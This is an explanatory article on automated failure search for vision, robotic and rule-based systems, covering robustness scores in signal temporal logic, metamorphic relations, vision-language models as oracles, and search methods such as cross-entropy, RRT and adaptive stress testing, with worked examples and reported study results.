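# Testing AI-enabled vision, robotic and rule-based systems with automatically generated failures

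## What failure search is, and what "likely to fail" can mean

Failure search is a kind of automated testing in which a program generates inputs to make a system fail. Engineers apply it to neural networks that read images, to robots, cars and drones, and to rule-based software such as collision warnings for pilots. In conventional testing, people write down the cases they think matter and check each one. A failure search starts from a requirement, tests the system against it on hundreds or thousands of inputs, and usually uses the results so far to choose what to try next. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) used the term for finding starting conditions under which a trained agent, such as the driver of a simulated car, fails catastrophically.

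### The parts of a test

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, ran such a search on the driving software of a commercial self-driving truck. The software was the *system under test*, meaning the component or whole machine whose failures the tester wants to find. It ran in an *environment*, here a simulated highway where another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck. The *test input* is everything the tester chooses for one run. Here it was a sequence of errors, one per time step, that the testers added to the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position. The *requirement* was that the truck should not hit that vehicle, and a *failure* is any run that breaks the requirement. The *oracle* is the procedure that decides whether a run passed or failed. Many oracles also return a robustness score, which measures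 how close the run came to failing.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020), the standard survey of the field, describes the same arrangement in general terms. Cyber-physical systems are machines in which software and physical parts interact over time, such as robots, cars and aircraft. An adversary disturbs the environment, which can mean adding sensor noise or changing the weather or the behaviour of other road users. The requirement covers the system and its surroundings together, since whether a car hits a pedestrian also depends on the pedestrian. In one of the survey's examples, two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same moment.

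That is a *safety property*, a statement that some bad event never happens, and a single recorded run is enough to refute it. A statement that something good will eventually happen is harder to test, because the good event could still happen after the run ends. Testers solve this by adding a deadline, as in "The vehicle reaches its goal within 100 seconds", which a single run can refute.

A failure is different from a *fault*, the wrong or missing piece of software behind it. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a review of 247 papers on robot testing, makes this distinction. A search finds runs that went wrong, but someone still has to work out why they did.

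Most of this testing happens in simulators, where tests are cheap and repeatable and a robot can crash without hurting anyone. But Chur and colleagues list friction, material deformation and sensor noise among the things that simulators reproduce badly. A failure in simulation is therefore, strictly, a failure of the system together with the simulator, and some such failures would not happen on the real machine.

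### Black-box and white-box testing

*White-box* testing uses the system's code, equations or network weights, while *black-box* testing uses only its inputs and outputs. Corso and colleagues call a system a black box if its workings are unknown, or if they are known but too complicated to reason about. A large neural network is a black box in the second sense, even to the people who trained it.

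White-box access can make it possible to prove that a neural network has a property, which no amount of black-box testing can do. Formal verification checks whether the property holds for every input in some region. Researchers most often study local robustness, which means that every image within a small pixel change of a given image gets the same label. The verifier looks for a counterexample, and if it can show that none exists, the property holds.

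Verifying a neural network can take a lot of time and memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that the problem is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, a simple and very common kind that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. A verifier that always reaches an answer may therefore need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Memory is also a limit, because standard tools have to hold the weights and further matrices of bounds on one graphics processor.

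In the 2026 edition of the field's annual competition, described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of its test questions let only a single pixel vary. The competition also had two vision transformers, the type of network behind many current vision systems, but the team that proposed them had cut them to two and three layers to make them tractable. The shortened transformers classified only about 60 per cent of a standard set of small images correctly.

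Robots controlled by large pretrained models are even harder to verify. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, say that models that turn camera images and instructions in everyday language directly into robot actions are far beyond existing verifiers. They instead send every action through a second network with two layers of 32 units and verify only that network, leaving the large model unverified. This works for requirements that a few simple sensor readings can express, such as keeping clear of obstacles.

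Systems may need black-box testing because their workings are secret, as well as because they are large. A ship's propulsion, navigation and collision-avoidance systems may come from different companies. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) describes how suppliers hand over compiled models that hide the algorithm inside. The tester connects these models and sees only the signals that pass between them. An outside assessor or a regulator will often be in the same position. Even with full access to every component, testing each one separately would miss failures caused by interactions between components that work correctly on their own.

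Black-box methods also carry over easily from one system to another. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) says that black-box generators for image classifiers are less configurable than white-box ones but work across many network designs. However, black-box testing can't guarantee that a system with a continuous range of inputs is free of failures, because no finite number of passed tests rules out a failure somewhere between the tested inputs.

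### Verification, validation and the three tasks

Corso and colleagues use *verification* to mean proving that a system meets its requirements, and *validation* to mean making sure that it does its intended job where people will use it. A system can pass verification and still fail validation if its requirements are incomplete. For example, a robot might provably stay half a metre away from people, but nobody wrote a requirement about stairs. Their survey classes its methods as validation because they test full prototypes in simulated operating conditions. Sitorus and colleagues, however, point out that verification researchers count the search for counterexamples as part of their own subject.

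The survey then separates three tasks. Let $x$ be the test input, $f(x)$ the run the simulator produces from it, and $\psi$ the set of runs that satisfy the requirement. Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of $x$ under a model of the environment, which experts can write down or fit to data. If that model describes real use, $p(x)$ is the *operational distribution*.

*Falsification* is the task of finding any input that breaks the requirement:

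$$\text{find } x \text{ such that } f(x) \notin \psi$$

Falsification does not use the density $p(x)$, so an unlikely input counts as much as a likely one. Many falsification methods stop at the first counterexample. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) sets the more demanding goal of finding many different counterexamples to the same requirement, because variety helps engineers trace the cause.

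*Most-likely failure analysis* looks for the failing input with the highest density:

$$\arg\max_x \; p(x) \quad \text{such that } f(x) \notin \psi$$

*Failure probability estimation* asks how often the system fails when inputs arrive as the model predicts:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\}\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so the expectation is the long-run share of draws from $p$ that are failures. Solving one of these tasks does not solve the next. For example, the most likely single failure may account for a tiny part of $P_{\text{fail}}$ if thousands of slightly less likely ones surround it.

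These tasks came from different fields. Software testers had long disagreed about whether to probe a program for bugs or to run it on typical inputs and wait for failures. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues called these practices debug testing and operational testing in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (1998). Control engineers adopted temporal logic, a formal language from the 1970s for statements about how things change over time. Around 2010, researchers developed scores for how well a signal satisfies such a statement, and falsification software uses those scores. Importance sampling came from the study of rare events. It makes failures more frequent in simulation, then corrects the estimate for the increase. Uesato and colleagues applied it to agents trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards.

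### Four probabilities

Failure search has mixed origins, so "this system fails with high probability" can mean several things. In an invented example, a hospital is about to buy delivery robots, and a failure search runs 1,000 simulated deliveries. The robot hits something in 600 of them. Nearly all the tests the search chose involve one unusual kind of scene, in which a mirror-finished trolley crosses the corridor just as the ceiling lights go out. Such a scene comes up in one real delivery in ten million.

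The *hit rate*, the share of generated tests that fail, is 60 per cent. It depends on both the search and the robot, so a better search algorithm would raise it without any change to the robot.

The *per-input failure probability* is the chance that one fixed scene fails when the tester runs it again. Sensor noise and timing differ from run to run, so one of the 600 scenes might fail in 90 reruns out of 100 and another in only 20. Uesato and colleagues give the definition. Let $Z$ stand for all the randomness that the tester does not control, and let $c(x,Z)$ equal 1 if the run fails and 0 if it passes. Then the per-input failure probability is

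$$r(x) = \Pr\big(c(x,Z) = 1\big)$$

Testers call a test *flaky* if its verdict changes between runs of the same input.

The *operational likelihood of a failing input* is how often the input occurs in use, regardless of how the robot responds. For the dark corridor with the mirrored trolley, this is one in ten million. When quantities such as position and brightness are continuous, any exact scene has probability zero, so the figure must be either the probability of a region of similar scenes or a probability density.

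The *operational failure probability* is the chance that a delivery in real use ends in a failure. The dark corridor adds at most one in ten million to it, even if the robot crashes there every time. Suppose the robot also sometimes clips people standing in doorways. That scene comes up in one delivery in a hundred, and the robot clips someone in one of every thousand such scenes, so the doorway adds one in 100,000, a hundred times as much as the corridor. If the hospital's supplier runs 100,000 deliveries a day across all its customers, there would be about one doorway collision a day, while the corridor scene would come up about once every hundred days. Yet a search that ran all 1,000 of its tests on the doorway scene would find only one failure on average.

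The hit rate and the operational failure probability are averages of the same function $r(x)$ with different weights. If $q(x)$ is the density of the inputs that the search picks, then

$$\text{expected hit rate} = \int r(x)\,q(x)\,dx, \qquad P_{\text{fail}} = \int r(x)\,p(x)\,dx$$

$q$ need not resemble $p$, and making them differ helps when the only aim of a search is to find a failure quickly. Uesato and colleagues state that the quickest possible search would repeatedly test the input with the highest $r(x)$. This choice ignores how often that input occurs in use. A very reliable system that almost always fails on a few rare inputs could therefore show a hit rate close to 100 per cent.

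The truck experiment shows the gap on a real product. Warner and colleagues first drew position errors at random from their noise model and got no collisions in 2,000 runs. They then compared two search methods over 300 runs each. Adaptive stress testing, which trains an adversary by reinforcement learning, caused a collision in 94.6 per cent of runs. Diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous errors found so far, did so in 3.1 per cent. But its collisions came from far more plausible errors, with an average log-probability of about −1,491, against −2,870 for adaptive stress testing. It therefore looks more useful for someone who wants to know what might go wrong on a highway. Neither percentage is a crash rate for the truck. The random runs do not give one either, because the testers chose the noise model as an upper limit on permissible sensor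 error and did not measure it on real sensors.

Frankl and colleagues described the practical consequence for ordinary software twenty years before failure search reached trained agents. If debug testing finds many failures that have negligible rates in use, the effort of testing and repair is wasted because the program barely gets more reliable. In their mathematical models, debug testing came out ahead in some special cases and operational testing in others, so the models did not settle the argument in favour of operational testing. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) extended the complaint to neural networks in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*. They cite an older study of conventional software in which about a third of the bugs would each have needed some 5,000 years of normal use to appear, and they want testers to look for failures where the operational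 distribution is dense.

There are still good reasons to care about rare failures. Frankl and colleagues weigh a bug only by how often it causes failures and acknowledge that they leave out the consequences, but in the truck experiment the less plausible collisions were also more violent. One repair can also remove a whole region of failing inputs, including some common ones. The operational distribution may also be a guess. Zhao and colleagues note that developers often collect equal amounts of training data per category, which hides how often each category occurs in practice, and that use can change after deployment. For example, if the hospital bought mirrored trolleys, the one-in-ten-million figure for the dark corridor would no longer hold.

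## Deciding whether a run failed, and how close it came

A bare pass or fail gives a search very little to work with. If the first 500 tests all pass, nothing in the verdicts shows which of them came nearest to failing. Most searches therefore rely on the robustness score, written $\rho$. It is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it broke it, and its size measures by how much. Falsification then becomes a minimisation problem:

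$$\min_x \; \rho\big(f(x)\big)$$

Any input that brings the score below zero is a counterexample. For a simple requirement such as avoiding collisions, testers can choose the score by hand. Corso and colleagues note that the distance at closest approach is a common choice. Requirements with several parts, conditions and deadlines need a more systematic method.

### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic is a form of temporal logic for measured quantities, such as speed or distance. Its smallest statements compare one quantity with a limit. "Not", "and" and "or" combine these statements, and three operators add time. "Always" means a statement holds at every instant in a time window, and "eventually" means it holds at one or more instants in the window. "Until" means one statement holds up to the moment another becomes true.

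Each way of building a requirement has a matching rule for the score. These are the standard rules, as set out by Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*:

| Requirement | Score |
|---|---|
| quantity is at least $c$ | quantity minus $c$ |
| quantity is at most $c$ | $c$ minus quantity |
| not A | minus the score of A |
| A and B | the smaller of the two scores |
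| A or B | the larger of the two scores |
| always A | the lowest score of A in the window |
| eventually A | the highest score of A in the window |
| A until B | at each instant in the window, the smaller of B's score then and A's lowest score so far; then the highest of these values |

A score of exactly zero is inconclusive, as *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) points out. A car travelling exactly at the speed limit scores zero whether it was required to stay below the limit or not to exceed it, even though it fails only the first requirement.

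Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues illustrate the rules with a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The score is 120 minus the top speed in that window. In one run, the car eases off the throttle shortly before the window closes and peaks at 119.6, which scores about 0.4. In the other, it stays at full throttle and reaches 120.2, which scores about −0.2. The car in the passing run also exceeds 120 just after the window closes, which the requirement allows. In both runs, the speed at 20 seconds alone decides the score. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues call that moment the critical time, and an engineer trying to explain a failure could start there.

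The aircraft requirement from the previous section takes a little more work. With $d_h$ and $d_v$ for the horizontal and vertical distances between the two aircraft in feet, it reads:

$$\Box\,\neg\,(d_h < 500 \;\wedge\; d_v < 100)$$

The box means "always", $\neg$ means "not" and $\wedge$ means "and". At any instant, one sufficient separation is enough, so the score for that instant is the larger of the two margins. "Always" then takes the lowest of these scores over the whole run:

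$$\rho = \min_t \; \max\big(d_h(t) - 500,\; d_v(t) - 100\big)$$

Suppose a run has three recorded instants. In the first, the aircraft are 600 feet apart horizontally and 80 vertically. The margins are 100 and −20, and the instant's score is the larger, 100. In the second, distances of 520 and 90 feet give margins of 20 and −10, and a score of 20. In the third, distances of 450 and 130 feet give margins of −50 and 30, and a score of 30. The run's score is the lowest of the three, 20. It passes because the two separations were never too small at the same instant, although each was too small at some point.

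### Scales, smoothing and what counts as close

The rules compare margins directly, even if one is in metres and another in degrees. The choice of scale can't turn a pass into a failure, but it can change which run looks closest to failing. Suppose that at the worst moment of a second flight, the aircraft are 450 feet apart horizontally and 115 vertically. That flight scores 15, so a search would rank it closer to failure than the first flight, which scored 20. If the tester instead divides each margin by its limit, the first flight scores 20/500, or 0.04, and the second scores 15/100, or 0.15. The search would then rank the first flight closer to failure and build on that one instead.

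Larger differences in scale can hide a signal completely. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, discuss a car that must be going faster than 20 whenever its engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute. The score at each instant is the larger of two margins, 4,000 minus the engine speed and the car's speed minus 20. At 1,500 revolutions per minute the engine margin is 2,500, so no realistic change in the car's speed affects the score. The effect is reversed in a requirement joined by "and", because the score is then the smaller margin.

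Zhang and colleagues measured how the scale of a signal affects a standard falsification tool. They ran 30 trials on each of five versions of a requirement that a car's speed and its engine speed both stay below fixed limits. Then they multiplied the car's speed and its limit by the same constant, which leaves the set of failures unchanged. In the original units, the tool found a failure in an average of 11.2 trials out of 30. The average rose to 29.6 when the car's speed was divided by 100 and fell to 0.4 when it was multiplied by ten.

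Multiplying by ten brings the two signals to a similar size, which is roughly what an engineer would do to normalise them. It made the search much worse here, because the search concentrated on the engine-speed limit, which the simulated car could not break, rather than the speed limit, which it could. Normalising also requires the range of each signal, which Corso and colleagues note may not be known in advance.

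Zhang and colleagues' method instead picks one part of the requirement before each test and tries to lower only that part's score. It favours the part whose score has fallen by the largest proportion so far, but still tries the other from time to time. Proportions do not depend on units, and the method averaged between 27.6 and 29.4 successes out of 30 at every scale. A requirement whose parts are joined by "or" fails only if both parts fail at the same instant, so the method scores one part only at times when the other is already broken. The method handled only requirements with two parts.

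Smoothing deals with a different weakness. A minimum depends on one instant, so changes anywhere else in the run leave the score as it was, and the score has a kink wherever the critical time jumps. Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues (2025), in *STLCG++*, describe smooth replacements for the minimum and maximum. One of them is

$$\text{smooth minimum} = -\,\frac{\ln\big(e^{-\beta s_1} + e^{-\beta s_2} + \cdots + e^{-\beta s_n}\big)}{\beta}$$

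where $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the scores to combine and a larger $\beta$ brings the result closer to the true minimum. For the aircraft scores of 100, 20 and 30, $\beta = 0.1$ gives 16.9 and $\beta = 1$ gives almost exactly 20. At the lower setting, the instant that scored 30 has some influence too. The error of one such step is at most $\ln(n)/\beta$, according to *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* (2019).

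A smooth score is most useful to gradient-based methods, which need derivatives that a black box does not supply. It does little to fix mismatched units, because a margin thousands of units larger than the smallest one still has almost no effect on the score. It can also have the wrong sign near zero. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) offers a version in which a positive score guarantees that the run met the requirement. A negative score does not prove a failure, so a falsification tool would still have to confirm any failures it finds with the exact score.

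Even with sensible units, how close a run came to failing depends partly on how the tester chooses to combine its margins. *Search-based Testing of Simulink Models with Requirements Tables* (Formica, George and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a steam condenser whose pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 and whose temperature must stay above 79.3. One run has a pressure of 87.25, in the middle of its range, but a temperature of 79.300001. Another has a pressure of 87.45 and a temperature of 79.35, both fairly near their limits. The first run is closer to failing by its worst margin, but the second is closer by the average. Formica and colleagues accept both measures as valid and use the worst margin.

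Their tool builds the score from tables of conditions and required results, which engineers already write, so nobody has to learn temporal logic. It found failures for 85 per cent of 60 combinations of a model and a table. However, for requirements of the form "if this happens, then that must follow", the generated code sets the score to infinity while the condition is false, so the score can't guide a search towards making the condition true.

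### Metamorphic relations

All of this assumes that someone can define correct behaviour in terms of measurable signals. No formula over pixel values defines a picture of a pedestrian. For robot arms in a simulator, testers can write a check, known as a symbolic oracle, on the positions of the objects. In one common benchmark, "pick up" means the robot lifts the object by at least two centimetres for five consecutive frames. But every task needs its own check, and this one would pass a robot that knocked over the other objects on the table.

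*Metamorphic testing* avoids the need to know the right answer. The tester runs the system on one input, changes the input in a known way, runs it again and checks whether the output changed as it should have. The expected connection between the two runs is a *metamorphic relation*. Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, give the example of software that looks for lesions in medical images. If a tester attaches an unrelated region to the edge of an image, the software should still find every lesion it found before. The tester does not have to know how many lesions there are. The changed image does have to remain a valid input, and software that never finds any lesions would satisfy the relation perfectly. (Comparing two versions of a system on the same input also avoids the need for a right answer.)

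Valle and colleagues applied the idea to vision-language-action models, which control robots using images and instructions and are too large for existing verifiers. They used five relations between a change in the input and the robot's expected behaviour. Replacing "pick" with "grab", adding an object away from the target or slightly changing the lighting should barely change the robot's path. Changing "Pick the apple" to "Don't pick the apple" should alter the path or stop the robot. Moving the target should shift the path roughly in proportion.

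The Fréchet distance has been used to compare two paths. It is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk along one path and a dog along the other, with neither turning back. When a change should not affect the path, the allowed distance minus the measured distance works as a robustness score, so a search for failures could try to reduce it. Each score requires two runs, one with the change and one without.

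The study covered five models, two simulated robots and four tasks. It started from 1,864 runs that had passed the symbolic oracle and applied all five changes to each, which made 9,320 follow-up tests. The number of violations depended heavily on how much difference the testers allowed:

| Threshold | Failed symbolic oracle only | Violated relation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 640 | 3,527 | 3,655 |
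| 0.2 m | 1,776 | 1,991 | 2,519 |
| 0.3 m | 2,877 | 882 | 1,418 |

The follow-up tests violated their relation in 77, 48 and 25 per cent of cases at the three thresholds. These rates are weak evidence of how reliable the robots are, because Valle and colleagues had set the thresholds at about the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis, which made similar rates likely. Comparing the relations is more informative. Even at the loosest threshold, adding an irrelevant object caused the most violations in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

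Valle and colleagues acknowledge that a violated relation is also only a possible fault, since a robot may reach the apple just as well by another route. They had two experts describe a sample of 192 failures to see what each kind of oracle caught. The symbolic oracle mostly caught unfinished tasks and wrong sequences of actions. The relations more often exposed collisions, unsteady movement and needlessly long paths, many of them in runs that ended with the object in the right place.

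### Vision-language models as judges

People can usually tell from a video whether a robot did its job, but they can't watch a hundred thousand videos. In *VISOR*, Saurabh, Valle and colleagues (2026) tested whether a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, could judge the videos instead. They gave the model a video's frames in order, along with the robot's instruction, and asked it to answer "Successful" or "Failure". In a separate prompt, they asked it to rate the quality of the work as high, medium or low. Each judgment took about seven seconds and cost about three US cents.

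In a small pilot, four open models labelled every video a success, so Saurabh and colleagues dropped them. They ran the full test with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, so current models may do better. The test set had 1,032 simulated videos of four tasks, half of them successes, and each model judged the set ten times. The error rates below follow from the precision and recall that Saurabh and colleagues report:

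| Task | GPT: successes labelled failures | GPT: failures labelled successes | Gemini: successes labelled failures | Gemini: failures labelled successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move near | 75% | 5% | 27% | 57% |
| Pick up | 46% | 16% | 16% | 54% |
| Put in | 26% | 2% | 35% | 18% |
| Put on | 25% | 3% | 13% | 42% |

GPT was too strict and Gemini was mostly too lenient. Answering "Successful" every time would score 0.667 on this test set by F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. GPT scored below that on two tasks and Gemini on one.

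The judges often accepted a run in which the arm almost placed the object, or went through the right motions without finishing. They also accepted some runs with the wrong object, such as a Coca-Cola can placed in the basket when the instruction specified a Pepsi can. They were less accurate at rating quality. The best result was GPT's on the "put on" task, where its rating matched the human one 48 per cent of the time. The judges tended to overlook vibration, a loose grip or a slight collision in the middle of a run.

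The models' uncertainty was a poor guide to which results people should check for errors. GPT gave its success-or-failure verdicts an average probability of about 98 to 99 per cent, and Gemini gave its own more than 99.9 per cent. The correlation between uncertainty and the size of the error was never higher than 0.31 and was often close to zero.

### What a wrong oracle does to a search

An oracle's mistakes matter more in a search than in random testing. Random tests trigger them only as often as they happen to sample the inputs that cause them. A search looks for low scores, and a low score may mean that the system failed or that the oracle was wrong. If the oracle wrongly fails good runs in some part of the input space, the search will concentrate its tests there, as it would around a real fault.

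False alarms can outnumber real failures even before that happens. Suppose a robot fails 5 per cent of its pick-up tests, and GPT judges them with the error rates in the table. Out of 1,000 random tests, GPT would flag about 42 of the 50 real failures, along with about 436 successful runs. Only about one flagged run in eleven would be a real failure. A search that tried variations on the flagged runs would mostly be varying successful runs that GPT had misjudged.

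The oracle can also correctly apply a requirement that is wrong. Workshop slides from the Toyota Research Institute of North America warn that "Never crash" is not a sufficient requirement for a car when another road user is adversarial. A search that controls the other car can drive it into the car under test and report collisions that no driver could have avoided. The slides propose a formal requirement with an "unless" clause. Corso and colleagues describe another remedy, which is to penalise tests in which the other road users break traffic laws.

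Testers can find false alarms by replaying the reported failures. Formica and colleagues, for example, checked their results for one model in tests with real hardware attached. Wrongly passed runs are harder to notice, because nobody has a reason to look at them. With Gemini as the oracle, more than half of the failed "move near" runs would have counted as passes, and the search would have moved on from inputs that made the robot fail. To find such cases, testers would also have to inspect a random sample of the passes, which would let them estimate how often the oracle misses a failure.

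## Choosing the next input by optimisation, planning and reinforcement learning

Even with a robustness score for every run, the tester has to decide what to run next. Search methods differ mainly in how much access to the simulator they need. Some need only a score at the end of each run. Others have to read the simulator's state partway through and return to it later, or choose the disturbances step by step during the run. More access can greatly reduce the number of tests needed, but many simulators don't offer it.

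### Random and space-filling tests

Random sampling works without a score. The tester draws each input uniformly from the allowed range and stops at the first failure. If a share $v$ of that range fails, the chance of finding at least one failure in $n$ tests is

$$1-(1-v)^n$$

and the first failure takes $1/v$ tests on average. With a budget of 1,500 tests, random sampling is practically certain to succeed if one input in 100 fails. The chance drops to 78 per cent if one in 1,000 fails, and to 1.5 per cent if one in 100,000 does. The share $v$ measures only how much of the range fails, regardless of how often those inputs occur in use.

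Random sampling leaves clumps and gaps, while space-filling sampling spreads the tests more evenly. Corso and colleagues describe two measures of evenness. Dispersion is the radius of the largest ball in the input space that contains no test. Star discrepancy is the largest difference, over all regions, between a region's share of the tests and its share of the volume.

Spacing test inputs evenly helps when each input consists of a few numbers, but most inputs that change over time have far more. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that simulates five cars in a line. The tester sets the throttle and brake of the front car in 20 consecutive segments, so each input has 40 numbers. Testing every combination of only their highest and lowest values would take $2^{40}$ runs, more than a trillion.

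### Evolutionary search and simulated annealing

Evolutionary search needs no access to the system under test beyond a score for each input. It keeps a population of test inputs and replaces them each generation. Selection favours the inputs with the lowest scores as parents, crossover combines parts of two parents, and mutation makes small random changes.

*Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2026) used a small genetic algorithm to test a simulated car on a winding track. A neural network steered the car using images from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The test input was the positions of three round obstacles, and the score was the shortest distance between the car and any obstacle or track edge. Each generation had four arrangements of obstacles. Two came from crossover, which merged the obstacles of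 two parents at random, and two from mutation, which shifted some of one parent's obstacles.

Crossover is useful if different parts of an input contribute separately to a failure. One arrangement might have an obstacle that pushes the car to the left, and another might have one that blocks the left side further on. Neither causes a crash alone, but a child that inherits both obstacles could. If the parents are dangerous only because of how their parts combine, crossover tends to break up those combinations.

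Simulated annealing changes a single input at random and always keeps a change that lowers the score. If the change raises the score by $\Delta$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta}$. The tester increases $\beta$ over time so that the search accepts fewer bad changes. For example, when $\Delta$ is 2, the probability is 37 per cent at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 2 per cent at $\beta = 2$. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a local minimum, where every small change makes the input safer even though a failure exists elsewhere.

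### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method adjusts a probability distribution over inputs. It draws a batch of tests, keeps the worst runs, refits the distribution to them and repeats. Corso and colleagues report that the share kept is usually 1 to 20 per cent.

In an invented example, a car misjudges the distance to the vehicle ahead. Its error follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 metre, and it crashes if the error exceeds 4 metres. Random draws would cause a crash about once in 31,600 runs. The cross-entropy method begins with 1,000 draws from this distribution. Probably none of them causes a crash, but the worst tenth have errors above 1.3 metres and average about 1.75 metres. The method therefore moves the mean of its sampling distribution to 1.75 metres and draws again. If the standard deviation stays fixed, the next two updates move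 the mean to about 3.3 metres, where around a quarter of the tests end in a crash, and then to about 4.2 metres, where nearly 60 per cent do.

When the method refits the distribution, it weights each kept run by $p(x)/q(x)$, the input's density in the environment model divided by its density in the current sampling distribution. This gives more weight to the more ordinary bad runs, so the mean settles just above 4 metres. Without the weights, the mean would keep drifting towards larger and less plausible errors.

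A single bell curve can cover only one cluster of failures well. If the car also crashed when the error was below −4.5 metres, the distribution would still drift towards the positive errors, and the tests would almost never find the crashes caused by negative errors.

### Path planning

Path planners come from robotics, where they find a route for an arm or a vehicle. A tester can use one to find a route from the simulator's initial state to a failing state, with the disturbances as the steering. The most common choice is the rapidly exploring random tree, or RRT. It stores the states that it has reached so far as a tree, and repeats four steps:

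1. Pick a random target state, such as a position and speed for every vehicle.
2. Find the state in the tree that is nearest to the target.
3. Look for a disturbance that moves the simulation from that state towards the target.
4. Simulate the disturbance and add the new state to the tree.

Most of the random targets fall in large unexplored areas, so the tree grows towards those areas. Runs that begin the same way share a single simulation of that beginning.

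Rapidly exploring random trees (RRT) need a simulator that exposes its state and can return to earlier states, either by loading them or by replaying the disturbances that led there. Replay is unreliable when the tester can't control all the randomness. RRT also needs a suitable measure of distance between states. A parking space one metre to the side of a car is close on a map, but the car can't move sideways into it. Corso and colleagues note that straight-line distance doesn't account for such limits, and that planners may perform poorly if the simulation can reach only a small part of the state space.

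Elimelech and colleagues point out that this kind of planning does not suit tests in which the tester chooses a scene before the run and changes nothing afterwards. The tester also cannot choose the lidar images directly, because they depend on where the car goes. Their alternative, *meta-planning*, builds a tree of whole tests. Each node holds an arrangement of obstacles and the run it produced, and each branch is a change to some of the obstacles.

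In 80 per cent of its steps, this version of RRT picks the node where the car came closest to a collision. In the rest, it draws a random arrangement of obstacles and picks the node most similar to it, which helps the search escape local minima. It then shifts some of the chosen node's obstacles at random. The simulation doesn't have to restart, because an obstacle cannot affect the car before the lidar detects it. If the lidar first detects a changed obstacle after 30 seconds, the simulator keeps the first 30 seconds and recalculates only the rest.

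Elimelech and colleagues made 20 attempts with each method on a short, a medium and a long track. These are the average numbers of tests before the first crash, with the number of simulated control steps in brackets:

| Method | Short track | Medium track | Long track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sampling | 84 (3,009) | 182 (11,564) | 240 (21,726) |
| Evolutionary search | 96 (3,457) | 193 (12,586) | 211 (19,357) |
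| Bayesian optimisation | 59 (2,199) | 123 (7,901) | 156 (14,411) |
| Meta-planning, closest run only | 78 (2,509) | 115 (5,503) | 143 (10,372) |
| Meta-planning, simplified RRT | 57 (1,766) | 96 (4,703) | 110 (7,518) |

Bayesian optimisation relies on a surrogate, a fast model that predicts test results (explained in the next section). The simplified RRT measures how similar two tests are by comparing only their obstacles. A fuller version that also compared the car's paths did about equally well overall.

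Judging by the random sampling results, about one arrangement in 84, one in 182 and one in 240 made the car crash. The number of random tests needed to find a crash has a standard deviation roughly equal to its mean, so chance could easily shift an average over 20 attempts by a fifth. Evolutionary search was 14 per cent slower than random sampling on the short track and 12 per cent faster on the long one, both within that range. It also used a very small population of four, so the experiment is weak evidence against evolutionary search in general. Chance is a less likely explanation for meta-planning's advantage on the long track, where it needed fewer than half as many tests as random sampling and about a third as much simulation. Elimelech and colleagues nevertheless say that other methods may work better in other scenarios.

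### Adaptive stress testing

None of these searches has to look for likely failures, although a tester can change the score to penalise unlikely disturbances. Adaptive stress testing makes likelihood part of the goal. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) models the search as a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. In this model, a decision-maker observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state that depends only on the current state and the action.

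Here the decision-maker is an adversary, and the state $s_t$ covers both the system under test and its surroundings at time $t$. The action is a disturbance $x_t$, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's turn. The simulator then advances by one step. The aim is to find the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in the set of failure states $E$:

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{such that } s_T \in E$$

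Three kinds of reward steer the adversary towards it:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

The miss distance $d$ measures how close the run came to failing, and $R_E$ is a fixed bonus. The logarithms sum to the logarithm of the product above, so among failing runs the most likely one has the highest total.

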